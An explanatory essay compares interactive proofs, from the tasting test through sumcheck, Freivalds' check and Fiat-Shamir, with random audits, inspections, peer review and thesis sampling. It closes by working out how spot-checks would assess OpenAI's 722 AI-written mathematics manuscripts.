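# Random spot-checks and surprise questions as human counterparts of randomness in interactive proofs

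## What do interactive proofs and random checks have in common?

An interactive proof lets someone with little time or knowledge test a claim made by someone with far more, by asking unpredictable questions and checking the answers. Computer scientists introduced the idea in 1985 and have since worked out how much it can establish. Tax authorities, safety inspectors, examiners and journal reviewers do something similar when they judge a body of work from a small, unpredictable part of it. Most of these human checks lack the guarantee that an interactive proof gives against any liar, however clever, and how close they come to it depends on a few conditions.

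### Believing someone who knows more

Interactive proofs and random checks address an old problem. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Goldman recounts how Socrates, in Plato's *Charmides*, asks whether a man can examine another who claims to know something, and tell a pretended doctor from a real one. If the examiner knew enough medicine to check the diagnosis, he would hardly need the doctor. The philosopher John Hardwig concluded that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind.

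Goldman thought that a novice could do better than that while remaining a novice. He proposed that a novice faced with two experts who disagree look at how well each one argues, how many other experts agree with each, what people who assess expertise think of them, what interests and biases each has, and how often each has been right before. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, doubts that this works where people need it most. A well-prepared debater can appear to argue better than a real expert. Agreement among experts counts for less if they copied one another's opinions, and judging how much copying is too much takes detailed knowledge of the field. Levy concludes that such criteria help people extend trust they have already placed well, but do little for someone who has no idea whom to trust.

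Levy describes two broad ways to assess a claim: judge the claim itself, which takes expertise, or judge the person who makes it. For some claims, a novice can instead ask a question that the expert can answer reliably only if the claim is true. The novice already knows the answer because she made the question herself.

### The tasting test

*Computational Complexity* (Arora and Barak, 2007) introduces interactive proofs with a woman who claims she can tell Coke from Pepsi. A slight variant shows the structure better. An expert points at two identical cups and says the left one holds Coke and the right one Pepsi. A second person has tasted both and notices no difference. A lecture on flavour chemistry would not help her, since she could not tell a correct lecture from one that only sounded convincing.

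Instead she asks the expert to turn around. She tosses a coin where the expert cannot see it. She swaps the cups if it lands heads and leaves them alone if it lands tails. The expert turns back, tastes, and says which is which. She compares the answer with the coin toss.

If the drinks differ and the expert can taste the difference, every answer will be right. If both cups hold the same drink, swapping them changes nothing, so the cups carry no information about the coin. Whether the expert guesses, always says "Coke on the left", or tests the drinks in a laboratory, the answer matches the coin with probability exactly 1/2.

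One correct answer could be a lucky guess, so the novice repeats the test with a fresh coin toss. Because the tosses are independent, a false claim survives *k* rounds with probability 1/2^*k*. That is 1 in 32 after five rounds, 1 in 1,024 after ten, and about 1 in a quadrillion after the fifty rounds in Arora and Barak's example. The novice still cannot taste any difference at the end, but she has good reason to believe that there is one.

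The figure of 1 in 1,024 is the chance that a false claim passes, not the chance that a claim that has passed is false. The second chance also depends on how plausible the claim was to begin with. Assume that a true claim always passes. After ten correct answers, someone who initially gave the claim even odds should put the odds at 1,024 to 1 in its favour, while someone who initially gave it one chance in a thousand should put them at roughly even. Ten rounds are too few for a very unlikely claim, but another ten take only a few minutes.

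She learns less from a failure than from a success, because an expert with a cold will fail even if the drinks differ. The test can confirm that the drinks differ, but not that they are identical.

### The terms

In interactive proofs, the expert is called the prover, the party that makes a claim and answers questions about it. The prover may know far more than the other side and may lie. The novice is the verifier, who has limited knowledge or time, asks the questions, and decides whether to accept the claim. A challenge is a question or test, chosen wholly or partly at random, that the verifier puts to the prover. Here the challenge is the pair of cups, in the order determined by the coin.

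Two properties make the procedure a proof. Completeness is the guarantee that an honest prover can get a true claim accepted, with high probability. Soundness is the guarantee that the verifier accepts a false claim with at most a small, stated probability, whatever the prover does. Arora and Barak's definition puts numbers on them:

- If the claim is true, there is a prover for which Pr[verifier accepts] ≥ 2/3.
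- If the claim is false, then for every prover Pr[verifier accepts] ≤ 1/3.

The definition is strong mostly because its second line covers every strategy a prover could use, including ones that nobody has thought of yet and ones that would take unlimited computing power. The verifier, however, is limited to a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the claim. The probabilities come from the verifier's own coin tosses, so the guarantee holds without any estimate of how many provers are honest.

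Repetition improves both the 2/3 and 1/3 thresholds, so there is nothing special about these values, even if they look weak for a proof. In the tasting test, a true claim passes every round, so the verifier can require a pass in every round. A single round has a false-pass bound (an upper limit on the chance that one check passes a false claim) of 1/2, and *k* independent rounds reduce it to 1/2^*k*.

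The verifier shouldn't require a perfect score if an honest prover sometimes slips. A taster who is right nine times in ten would get all ten rounds right only about 35% of the time. The verifier should instead run more rounds and tolerate some errors. With twenty rounds and a pass mark of fifteen, this taster passes about 98.9% of the time and a pure guesser about 2.1%. With more rounds, the chances of failing this taster and of passing a guesser both shrink exponentially. All of this holds only if the verifier tosses a fresh coin every time, because a prover who has learned one sequence of tosses can pass whenever it is repeated.

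### From drinks to mathematics

Two groups developed interactive proofs independently. In *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985) contrasted proofs that can be written down in a book with proofs that can be explained in class, where listeners may interrupt with questions at the crucial points. The researchers remarked that writing for a book is harder, in the sense that the author has to answer all possible questions in advance.

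Their first example has the same structure as the tasting test. It uses arithmetic modulo *m*, which keeps only the remainder after dividing by *m*. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is a square, because 3 × 3 = 9 leaves remainder 2, but 3 is not a square. For a very large *m* whose factors are secret, nobody knew a fast way to tell whether a number was a square. The prover claims that a certain number *x* is not a square. The verifier picks a random number *r*, tosses a coin, and sends *r*² on heads or *x* times *r*² on tails. The prover must then say how the coin landed. If *x* is not a square, *r*² is a square and *x* times *r*² is not, so a powerful enough prover always answers correctly. If *x* is a square, both possible messages are random squares, so the prover can only guess.

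Babai (1985) gave the other version in *Trading Group Theory for Randomness*. Its two players are King Arthur, who tosses the coins, and the magician Merlin, who answers. Babai and Moran (1988) write that Arthur recognises Merlin's supernatural intellectual abilities but does not trust him. In this version Merlin sees each toss once Arthur has made it, but he cannot foresee the next one.

Goldwasser and colleagues observed that the verifier need not trust the prover, or even know what sort of machine it is, as long as it trusts that its own coins are random. Babai and Moran drew the awkward consequence that such a proof is hard to pass on to others. A list of ten correct answers won't convince an outsider who suspects that the taster and the coin-tosser were working together, whereas anyone can check a written proof later.

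To describe how much more one can prove by questioning than in writing, we need two classes of problem. NP is the class of claims that, when true, have a short written proof that is quick to check. For example, the claim that a timetable without clashes exists is in NP, because the timetable itself is the proof. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes.

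Claims that no solution exists, or that two things differ, often seem to lack a short written proof. For example, to prove that two networks of dots and lines are the same network under different names, you only need to give the renaming. To prove that they differ, you would apparently have to rule out every renaming, and for twenty dots there are about 2.4 billion billion. Mathew's *Interactive Proofs* introduces another approach with a colour-blind person who has two apples, one supposedly red and the other green. This person tosses a coin in secret to choose which apple to fetch from another room, then asks what colour it is. Similarly, a verifier can pick one of the two networks at random, scramble the names of its dots, and ask the prover which network it was. The prover can do better than guess only if the networks differ. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson found this procedure, and nobody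 has found a short written proof of difference that works for every pair of differing networks.

University of Ottawa's *Computational Complexity Lecture 9* (2023) includes a result that, under a hardness assumption most complexity theorists accept, any claim that can be proved in a fixed number of rounds of questioning also has a short written proof. The larger gain comes when the number of rounds can grow with the size of the problem. Adi Shamir proved that a verifier can then check exactly the claims in PSPACE, a class that contains all of NP and, as most researchers expect but nobody has proved, much more.

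### The human counterparts

The Ottawa notes liken an interactive proof to the cross-examination of a suspect in court. Four other practices resemble it at least as closely.

Tax and safety authorities audit a fraction of returns or workplaces. Inspectors visit factories, kitchens and laboratories unannounced to see them as they are on an ordinary day. Oral examiners ask questions that the candidate could not have rehearsed. Peer reviewers rarely have time to redo a whole study, so they check a few of its calculations, references or data points.

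All of these involve spot-checks, which examine a small part of a larger body of work or conduct. Only some are random audits, which choose their targets by chance, with known probabilities. An auditor who follows a hunch may be just as hard to predict as a coin toss, but no one can calculate a guarantee without knowing the probabilities.

The tasting test is convincing because it meets five conditions. Each human practice meets some of them and is comparable to the test only to that extent.

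1. The challenge is unpredictable. The coin is fair and the expert's back is turned. A chip in the rim of one cup would ruin the test, since the expert could follow the chipped cup and answer correctly without tasting anything. If the prover could foresee every question, questioning would add nothing to a written statement.

2. The prover fixes the work first. This is commitment: the claim or the work can no longer change once the prover knows the challenge. The expert says "Coke on the left" before the coin goes up, and the drinks stay in their cups. A company that could rewrite its accounts after hearing which entries the auditor wanted to see would pass every audit.

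3. A fault has a known chance of showing. The detection probability, the chance that a given check exposes a fault if there is one, is 1/2 in every round of the tasting test, because identical drinks are identical in every round. A single false entry in a long ledger shows only if the auditor happens to open that page.

4. The verifier can judge the answer. The novice compares a word with a coin, and needs no palate for that. An examiner usually judges an answer by knowing the subject, which is fine between teacher and student and much less so when the candidate knows more than the examiner. Socrates's difficulty with the doctor then returns.

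5. The result does not depend on the prover's motives. The bound of 1/2^*k* is the same for a confidence trickster, for an expert who is sincerely mistaken and for someone who does not care about getting caught. Tax audits work partly through deterrence, the compliance that an expected penalty produces, and so they depend on taxpayers who mind paying it.

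## Why must the prover be unable to predict the questions?

A prover who can predict every question can write out his answers in advance, and the verifier then learns as much by reading them as by asking the questions. Any advantage that questioning has over a written proof must therefore come from the verifier's randomness. The prover may eventually learn each random choice, but the timing matters a great deal.

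### A verifier who tosses no coins

Suppose the verifier follows a fixed rule that takes the claim and the answers so far and produces either the next question or a verdict. The rule can be as elaborate as she likes, with follow-up questions and traps for a careless liar. Soundness has to hold against every prover, including one who knows the rule.

When a claim is true, the honest prover applies the rule to it to find the first question, chooses his answer, and applies the rule again to find the next question. He continues until the rule produces a verdict, then sends the verifier a transcript of the conversation they would have had. The transcript is short because the verifier could have taken only a limited number of steps.

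She reads it with the rule beside her, checking that each question is the one the rule produces at that point and that the verdict at the end is "accept".

Suppose a false claim had a transcript that passed this check. A liar could read out its answers in a live conversation. The rule would produce the same questions as in the transcript, and the verifier would accept. Because she tosses no coins, she would accept every time, so her procedure would not be sound. In a sound procedure, then, a claim has a transcript that passes exactly when it is true. The transcript is therefore the kind of short written proof that NP requires, and Arora and Barak conclude that a verifier without coins can check the claims in NP and no others.

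A few coin tosses change little, because the prover can write out his answers for every possible outcome. Ten tosses, for example, allow only 1,024 different interrogations. A reader can check that the prover always gives the same answer when he has heard the same questions, and that enough of the 1,024 interrogations end in acceptance. This method fails only when there are too many possible outcomes to list. In *The Complexity of Space Bounded Interactive Proof Systems*, Condon gives a related result that verifiers with very little memory can check exactly the claims in NP if the number of tosses grows only with the logarithm of the claim's length.

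Even many coin tosses don't help a verifier who must never accept a false claim, however the coins land. One sequence of tosses, together with one conversation that ended in acceptance, would already prove the claim, and the prover could have written both down. To benefit from randomness, she has to tolerate some risk of error, though it can be as small as she likes.

### What the coins add

With enough coin flips and rounds, a verifier can check every claim in PSPACE, but no others. This is because a computer with polynomial memory, the limit that defines PSPACE, could go through every possible conversation one at a time, reusing the same memory, and calculate how well the best possible prover would do.

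Showing that she can get that far was harder. Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan found a way to check a total over an enormous number of cases, and Shamir extended the method to all of PSPACE. Lecture slides on the research site of the Estonian company Cybernetica describe the central procedure, called sumcheck. The prover claims a total and sends a short formula *s*, meant to describe how the total splits according to the first variable. The verifier checks that *s*(0) + *s*(1) equals the claimed total. Then she picks a random number *a* and asks the prover to defend the value *s*(*a*) in the same way, one variable at a time, until the only value left is one she can compute herself.

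She must pick *a* after he has sent the formula. Suppose the honest formula is *x* + 1, which gives a total of 1 + 2 = 3. A liar who wants to claim 6 can send the constant formula 3, since 3 + 3 = 6. The two formulas agree only at *x* = 2. If he knows she will pick 2, he is safe, because the value he must then defend is correct. Any other number leaves him with another false claim to defend in the next round.

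Most researchers expect NP and PSPACE to differ, but nobody has proved it. If they are equal, every claim that a verifier can check by questioning a prover also has a short written proof.

Proofs with a fixed number of rounds, by contrast, are expected not to need randomness. The University of Ottawa notes explain why. Under the hardness assumption mentioned earlier, a deterministic procedure can stretch a few coin tosses into a long sequence that works as well for the verifier as real tosses would. The prover can then write out his answers for every possible outcome of those few tosses, as he could with ten tosses. So there are probably short written proofs that two networks differ, even though nobody knows what they look like.

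Even where a written proof exists, random questions can still save the verifier nearly all of her work. Matrix multiplication is a good example.

### Checking a matrix product

In 1977, Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check a claimed product of two matrices (tables of numbers), *AB* = *C*, without multiplying *A* by *B*. The verifier picks a random column of numbers *x*, multiplies it by *B*, multiplies the result by *A*, and compares the outcome with *Cx*. If *C* is right, the two always match.

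A small example uses arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. Let *A* have the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), and let *B* have the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). The true product has the rows (0, 1) and (1, 1). One liar claims a matrix *C* with the rows (1, 1) and (1, 1), which is wrong only in the top left corner. A bolder one claims a matrix *C*′ with the rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), which is wrong in all four places. There are four possible probes:

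| Probe *x* | *A*(*Bx*) | *Cx* (one entry wrong) | *C*′*x* (all entries wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0), passes | (0, 0), passes |
| (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1), passes | (0, 0), caught |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1), caught | (1, 0), caught |
| (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 0), caught | (1, 0), passes |

A random probe catches a wrong product at least half the time, whatever the product's size. Let *E* be the difference between *AB* and *C*. If *C* is wrong, *E* contains a 1 in some column *j*. The probes can be sorted into pairs that differ only in position *j*. The two probes *x* in each pair give different values of *Ex* in the row containing that 1, so *Ex* cannot be zero for both. At most one probe in each pair therefore misses the error, and a wrong product passes with probability at most 1/2. With *k* independent probes, the bound is 1/2^*k*.

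For 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, a probe takes three million multiplications, while the schoolbook method takes a billion. For 2-by-2 matrices, redoing the multiplication would be quicker than a probe.

This protection fails if the prover knows the probe in advance. If the verifier announces that she always uses (1, 1), the bolder liar passes every time, even though every entry is wrong, and repeating the same probe doesn't help. Publishing a longer list of probes doesn't solve the problem for large matrices, because an error can vanish on ten known probes at once.

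Alpay and Başaran (2026), in *Self-Verifying Measurement Records*, measured the effect on real hardware. They wanted published performance figures for graphics processors to include evidence that would let any reader check a matrix product later without the original machine. Publishing the seed that generates the probes lets readers repeat the check, but it also lets a dishonest producer read the seed.

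Real processors round their results, so the test has to tolerate a small mismatch. On one processor, a producer who did not know the probe could hide an error of up to about 0.1% of the output at 16-bit precision and 0.5% at 8-bit precision, while a producer who knew it could hide an error of any size. Alpay and Başaran changed a product by half its overall size, choosing the error so that it would vanish on the published probe. The mismatch was 0.00024, within the tolerance. When they computed the probe from the claimed output instead, the mismatch for the same wrong product was 0.64, and the test rejected it.

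They also put one such error into four identical copies that were meant to be checked against one another. The copies agreed, and all four passed the test with the published probe. The experiment mainly demonstrates what the algebra already predicts. Repeating a predictable check on several machines can help against an accident on one of them, but not against someone who has given them all the same wrong result.

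### When may the prover hear the question?

Freivalds' verifier can choose her random vector in front of the prover once he has handed over *C*, because he can no longer change it. In the tasting test, however, the expert must not see the coin until he has answered, because the coin determines the correct answer.

In a public-coin proof, the verifier shows every coin toss as she makes it, while in a secret-coin proof, such as the tasting test, she may keep tosses to herself. Shafi Goldwasser and Michael Sipser proved that hiding the coins gives her only a small advantage, because whatever she can check with secret coins, she can also check with public coins and at most two more messages.

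They did this by turning a question about differences into one about size. Suppose an association claims 2,000 members, and a sceptic suspects that it has only 1,000. She has no time to count them, so she draws a random four-digit number and asks for a member whose telephone number ends in it. If the endings are evenly spread, the association can produce someone about 18% of the time with 2,000 members and about 10% of the time with 1,000. After several hundred requests, she can tell which membership figure is right. She can announce each number as she draws it, because by then the association can't add a member to match. But if the association had known the numbers before it closed its membership list, it could have recruited people to match them, and she would learn nothing.

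The same idea works for the two networks of dots and lines from the earlier example. If they are the same network with the dots renamed, scrambling the names in either one produces the same collection of versions. If they differ, the two collections don't overlap, so together they hold twice as many versions. (Networks with internal symmetries need a slightly different count.) To prove that the networks differ, the prover therefore has to show that the combined collection is large.

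The verifier draws a random rule that assigns a label to every possible network, draws a random label, and announces both. The prover looks for a version with that label and, if he finds one, proves that it belongs to the collection by giving the renaming that produces it. In the most favourable case under Arora and Barak's bounds, he succeeds at least 37.5% of the time when the networks differ and at most 25% when they are the same. Repeating the test 500 times, with a pass mark between those two rates, brings the chance of a wrong verdict below 1% in either case. The verifier needn't assume that the versions are evenly spread over the labels, because she drew the rule herself.

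Goldwasser and Sipser replace a test that relies on hidden coins with another test, which may require something quite different of the prover. Their theorem does not make it safe to reveal the coins in the original test, where a taster who can see the coin still passes without tasting anything.

The replacement also assumes that the verifier has enough memory to carry it out. Condon's survey includes an example by Cynthia Dwork and Larry Stockmeyer in which the verifier has almost no memory. She must check whether a long string of letters reads the same in both directions. The prover recites the string to her repeatedly. Before each recital she secretly tosses a coin, then follows along in her own copy, forwards on heads and backwards on tails. If the string is "abb", which is "bba" in reverse, no recital can match both directions, so each one fails with probability at least 1/2. If the prover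 could see the coin, he would recite the string in the direction she was about to check.

A verifier with very little memory can check more claims when her coins are secret. Suppose her memory grows only with the logarithm of the claim's length, which is enough to keep her place in a long document but not to remember its contents. Condon reports that with public coins, she can check only claims that an ordinary computer could settle by itself in a reasonable number of steps. With secret coins and as much time as she needs, she can check any claim that a computer could settle in exponential time, which is a far larger class. An inspector who cannot remember a whole ledger is probably closer to this verifier than to one with ample memory, so he may have more reason to keep his plans secret.

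In all of these tests, the verifier must keep each challenge unpredictable until the prover has committed to what it tests. The prover commits to the matrix *C* in Freivalds' test and to the formula in sumcheck. In the tasting test, the expert must commit to his answer as well as his claim, so the coin has to stay hidden for longer, until he has answered.

### Letting the prover work out the question

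A conversation with public coins still needs a verifier who is present to toss them, and its record is hard to pass on to outsiders. In 1986, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir proposed a way to avoid both problems. The prover computes the challenge himself by applying a hash function to everything he has sent so far. A hash function is a fixed public procedure that turns any text into a short, random-looking string of bits, and changing one letter of the text changes the string completely. The prover then answers the challenge and publishes the whole exchange, and anyone can run the hash function again to check that he used the right challenge.

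The person being tested can set the question himself if it depends on his message. He cannot easily choose one that suits him, because changing the message changes the question. Alpay and Başaran used this method when they computed the probe from the claimed output.

Fiat and Shamir's method does let a lying prover practise in private. Suppose a liar has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing a test. In a live conversation, he is caught if he fails. With Fiat and Shamir's method, he can discard the failed attempt, alter his message slightly and try again, and he needs about a thousand attempts to succeed. A computer can make that many very quickly, so designers use much smaller bounds, such as 1 in 2^100, which no computer could overcome by trial and error. The guarantee then covers only provers with limited computing power, whereas the bound for a live conversation holds however much computing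 power the prover has.

Cryptographers have proved the method sound in an idealised setting, where the hash function behaves like a huge table of truly random entries. A real hash function is a short program, so a prover can run it inside the computation he is making claims about. Researchers had known for two decades that this could defeat the method, but their only examples were proof systems designed to fail.

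*How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) shows the same failure in a standard system that companies use to certify that a program can produce a certain output. Whichever hash function the designers choose, there is a version of the system in which a cheating prover can write a program and prove that it produces an output it never produces. The program contains its own copy of the hash function, which lets the prover arrange for the challenge to suit him. The same system is sound when a live verifier tosses coins to choose the challenge.

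The researchers also showed that a cheat can rewrite almost any program so that it still computes the same thing but lets him "prove" an output of his choice. Testing the program would reveal nothing wrong. The attack only works on systems that can handle computations complicated enough to include the hash function, and it doesn't seem to work on very simple, standard ones. One company, Polyhedra, changed its system after the researchers alerted it.

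Experts disagree about how worrying the attack is. In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, Schneier (2025) still considers the circumstances "highly contrived", although he accepts that the result rules out any general proof that the method is secure. Khovratovich and his colleagues call the proof system natural and practical. These judgements conflict less than they seem to, because the proof system is ordinary but the programs that defeat it are peculiar. The attack poses little risk to users who run only programs they wrote themselves, and more to those who accept programs from strangers.

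A year later, *How to prove more false statements* (Fenzi, 2026) extended the attack to systems in which a program generates the statement to be proved. The challenge in these systems depended on the program, and a cheating prover could prepare a convincing transcript before the statement was fixed. Fenzi also proved that if the first challenge depends on the generated statement, the system is as sound as it would be without the program.

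This is a failure of commitment, as the matrix test shows. Suppose the prover computes his probe by hashing only *C*, before *A* and *B* are fixed. He can pick any *C*, work out the probe, and then choose *A* and *B* to pass the test. To prevent this, the hash must cover the whole claim, or something else must fix the rest in advance, as the published seeds for *A* and *B* do in Alpay and Başaran's records. Khovratovich and colleagues cite several real attacks on software that had left the claim out of the hash.

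### Poor coins

So far every coin has been fair. Real sources of randomness are not perfect, and the damage depends on how they go wrong.

Suppose the coin in the tasting test lands heads nine times in ten. A liar who always gives the answer for heads survives ten rounds about 35% of the time, compared with 1 time in 1,024 if the coin is fair. The verifier can make up for the bias by running more rounds, since about 66 rounds with the biased coin are as hard for him to survive as ten with a fair one.

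In other cases, repeating the check does not help. Suppose Freivalds' verifier draws a probe whose first number is always 0 and whose second is perfectly random. Nobody can predict the probe, but the matrix *C* in the table, which has one wrong entry, passes every time. An auditor who draws invoices by lot, but only from those above £1,000, leaves a similar gap, and people who pick "at random" by feel may do the same without noticing.

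*On the (Im)possibility of Cryptography with Imperfect Randomness* (Dodis, Ong and colleagues, 2004) shows that interactive proofs can work even when the verifier's random bits are flawed. The bits may be biased and may depend on one another in ways unknown to the verifier. The paper assumes little more than that they arrive in blocks, each partly unpredictable even to someone who knows all the others. For any interactive proof that works with perfect randomness, it shows how to build another that works with these weaker bits, in the same number of rounds and without any unproven assumption.

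Their construction begins with a public-coin version of the proof. In each round the verifier sends the prover a long block of imperfectly random bits, unprocessed. Functions called randomness extractors can combine such a block with a short string of truly random bits, the seed, to produce a result that is almost perfectly random. The verifier has no truly random bits for the seed, but the seed is so short that she can try every possible one. Each seed turns the block into a different question, and the prover has to answer them all. At the end she accepts if the original verifier would have accepted more than half of the resulting conversations. Most seeds produce almost perfectly random questions, so a lying prover fails in most of the conversations.

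This offers reassurance about what questioning can achieve with weak randomness, but little about tests that people already use. A verifier with a faulty source of randomness has to change the test, as the matrix example shows. She also needs some reason to believe that every block contains fresh uncertainty, and a sample that looks irregular is not enough to show this.

Dodis and colleagues proved, however, that encryption is impossible if nothing is known about the shared source of randomness except that it is slightly imperfect. The same is true of commitment, in which a sender fixes a message now and reveals it later, as if it were in a sealed envelope. Suppose she seals either a 0 or a 1. For the message to stay hidden no matter how the source is biased, the sealed 0 and the sealed 1 must look the same for practically every random string she might use. She can then almost always open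 the envelope as either, so the commitment doesn't bind her.

In a random audit, a company can commit to its accounts without sealed envelopes by giving the auditor a complete copy before she draws the entries she will examine. Only her draw has to be unpredictable, and the company can learn it once she has the copy.

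## How much can be learned by checking a random part of the work?

Suppose a company has handed over its accounts and cannot foresee which entries the auditor will draw. What the draw is worth now depends on how many entries are wrong. If a fraction *f* of the items is faulty, one random draw misses the faults with probability 1 − *f*, and *k* independent draws all miss with probability (1 − *f*)^*k*. The chance of catching at least one fault is therefore

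1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*.

| Share of items faulty | Chance that 1 draw finds a fault | Chance that 30 draws find one | Draws needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 10 | 96% | 29 |
| 1% | 1 in 100 | 26% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 3% | 2,995 |

The last column is roughly 3 divided by *f*. The number of items doesn't appear in the formula, so 299 draws work as well for ten million invoices as for ten thousand. Sampling therefore saves a lot of work when faults are common and the pile is large.

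Random checks can easily miss rare faults. If a ledger of 1,000 lines has one false entry, a single draw has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it. For a 95% chance, an auditor needs 2,995 draws if the same line can be drawn twice, and 950 if it can't. Ten rounds of the tasting test reduce the chance of a false pass to at most 1 in 1,024. Reaching the same bound by spot-checking takes 690 draws when 1% of items are faulty.

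The auditor can use the same arithmetic to interpret a sample with no errors. If thirty random entries are all correct, she can be 95% confident that at most about 9.5% of the ledger is wrong. After 300 correct entries, the limit falls to about 1%. The real share of errors may well be zero, but she cannot establish that from a sample.

All of this assumes that she recognises every fault she looks at. If she notices only half of them, *f* is in effect halved, and thirty draws from a ledger with 10% of its entries wrong give her about a 79% chance of catching at least one.

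### What peer reviewers look at

Peer reviewers usually check the central claim, a surprising number, or a method they have seen others misuse, and seldom choose parts at random. An experienced reviewer probably finds more faults this way than she would by choosing at random. But nobody can calculate how strongly her approval suggests that the paper is correct, because nobody knows how likely she was to check the part that was wrong. An author who knows reviewers' habits can also put a weak step where they are unlikely to look, such as a dull appendix.

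Journals can test reviewers by planting errors in a paper and counting how many they find. Schroter and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, did this with 607 reviewers for the medical journal BMJ. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first test paper, or 29%. Training made little difference. Three reviewers with that success rate, working independently, would all miss a given error 36% of the time. For a subtle error the real figure is likely to be higher, since an error that is hard for one reviewer to see is probably hard for the others too.

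Random selection doesn't have to give every item the same chance. Financial auditors often pick individual pounds at random and check the invoices that contain them, so a £10,000 invoice is a hundred times as likely to be checked as a £100 one. The probabilities are still known, so the formula still works, but *f* now stands for the share of the money that is misstated. A journal could do something similar by letting reviewers follow their suspicions and also asking them to check a few randomly chosen calculations or references, which would sometimes be ones nobody suspected.

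### Random checks of research

References are easy to spot-check because a checker can usually look up the source and see whether it supports the sentence. *Quotation errors in general science journals* (Smith and Cumberledge, 2020) checked 250 randomly chosen citations in leading journals and found that a quarter of the sources did not properly support the claim, with a margin of error of about five percentage points either way. In medicine, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) pooled 46 studies covering about 32,000 quotations. About 17% of the quotations were wrong, and 8% were seriously wrong. If 8% of a manuscript's citations were seriously wrong, an editor who looked up ten at random would have a 57% chance of finding at least one of those errors.

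Clinical trials get more thorough checks. Monitors visit hospitals and compare the values recorded for the trial with patients' original records, sometimes checking every value. Sheetz and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluating Source Data Verification as a Quality Control Measure in Clinical Trials*, analysed 1,168 trials and found that staff had corrected 3.7% of the recorded values for any reason, but only 1.1% as a result of this comparison. At that rate, a random sample of about 270 values would have a 95% chance of containing at least one that needed correcting. This is a strong argument for using sampling to detect copying errors, but it has little bearing on fraud, because a doctor who invents a patient can also invent the hospital record.

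How closely a checker examines each trial can matter more than how many trials he covers. John Carlisle, an anaesthetist and journal editor, examined 526 trials submitted to the journal *Anaesthesia* for his paper *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (2021). He had a spreadsheet of individual patient data for 153 of them, and judged that 44% of these contained false data, such as blocks of copied values. He had only the manuscript for the other 373, and found false data in 2%. He did not choose the 153 at random (he had asked for some of the spreadsheets because he was suspicious), so 44% is not an estimate for trials in general. Still, the gap is so large that a clean report based on manuscripts alone offers little reassurance.

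China re-examines a sample of theses nationwide after the degrees have been awarded, when the author can no longer revise them. Under rules issued in 2014, the authorities each year draw about 10% of doctoral theses and 5% of master's theses from the previous academic year's degrees. Since 2021 they have also drawn at least 2% of undergraduate theses. Three experts read each doctoral or master's thesis, and it fails if at least two of them reject it. If only one does, two more experts read it, and it fails if either of them rejects it.

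If each expert independently has a 60% chance of rejecting a poor thesis and a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a sound one, the rule fails 89% of the poor theses drawn and about 2% of the sound ones. Since only one doctoral thesis in ten is drawn, a poor one has about a 9% chance of being caught. A university that passed ten poor theses in a year would have about a 61% chance of having at least one caught, so the scheme is much better at finding careless universities than individual bad theses.

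Nobody routinely audits laboratories this way, but Barnett, Zardo and Graves (2018) simulated it in *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research quality*. In their model, laboratories that publish more are more likely to produce new laboratories with the same habits, so careless work spreads. Without audits, almost every simulation ended with laboratories at the highest possible rate of false findings. Auditing 1.94% of papers prevented this in 95% of simulations and cut false findings from 30.2 to 12.3 per 100 papers. The researchers estimated that auditing work funded by the US National Institutes of Health at this rate would cost $15.9 million a year.

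A sample that small cannot have found most of the bad papers. In the model, laboratories that failed an audit were removed, but most of the benefit came from related laboratories, which were assumed to take more care afterwards. It isn't known whether real scientists would react this way, and Barnett and his colleagues called for a trial to find out.

### The 722 manuscripts

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased AI model, which gave mathematicians far more to check than they could read. The manuscripts were grouped into 372 families of results on open problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, many of the proofs came with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, put the share of results with a complete Lean certificate at 42%.

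Suppose a panel picked thirty of the 722 manuscripts at random, read them well enough to catch every serious error, and found none. It could then conclude with 95% confidence that at most 67 of the 722 are faulty. That would be enough to reject the idea that most of the collection is worthless, but dozens of theorems could still be false, and a mathematician who wanted to build on a manuscript outside the sample would still have to check it herself.

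The first faults found had a common cause. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in one of them, which also broke a construction that the other two relied on. A random sample of thirty of the 722 would have included at least one of the three only 12% of the time, and the one with the sign error 4% of the time. A reader who drew one of the other two and took the borrowed construction on trust would have missed the error. The panel would learn more by drawing a result and then reading everything it depends on.

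A spot-check would also be more informative if it left out proofs that a computer has already checked. Of thirty results drawn from the whole release, about thirteen would have a Lean certificate. Finding no errors in the other seventeen would show only that the error rate among results without a certificate is below about 16%.

People have checked parts of the release since, though not by drawing lots:

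- OpenAI revised another fourteen manuscripts. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* attributes the discovery of the problems to the company's internal audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts with finding the error behind the three withdrawals. The difference matters. A systematic audit that turned up one such error would be fairly encouraging about the rest, whereas an error that outsiders came across within a day would suggest that there are more.
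- Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, went through thirty manuscripts in his own field. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that he thought only seven of them relevant, and that just one had a Lean proof.
- Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, examined 38 of the 372 families in search of reusable ideas, but did not certify the proofs.
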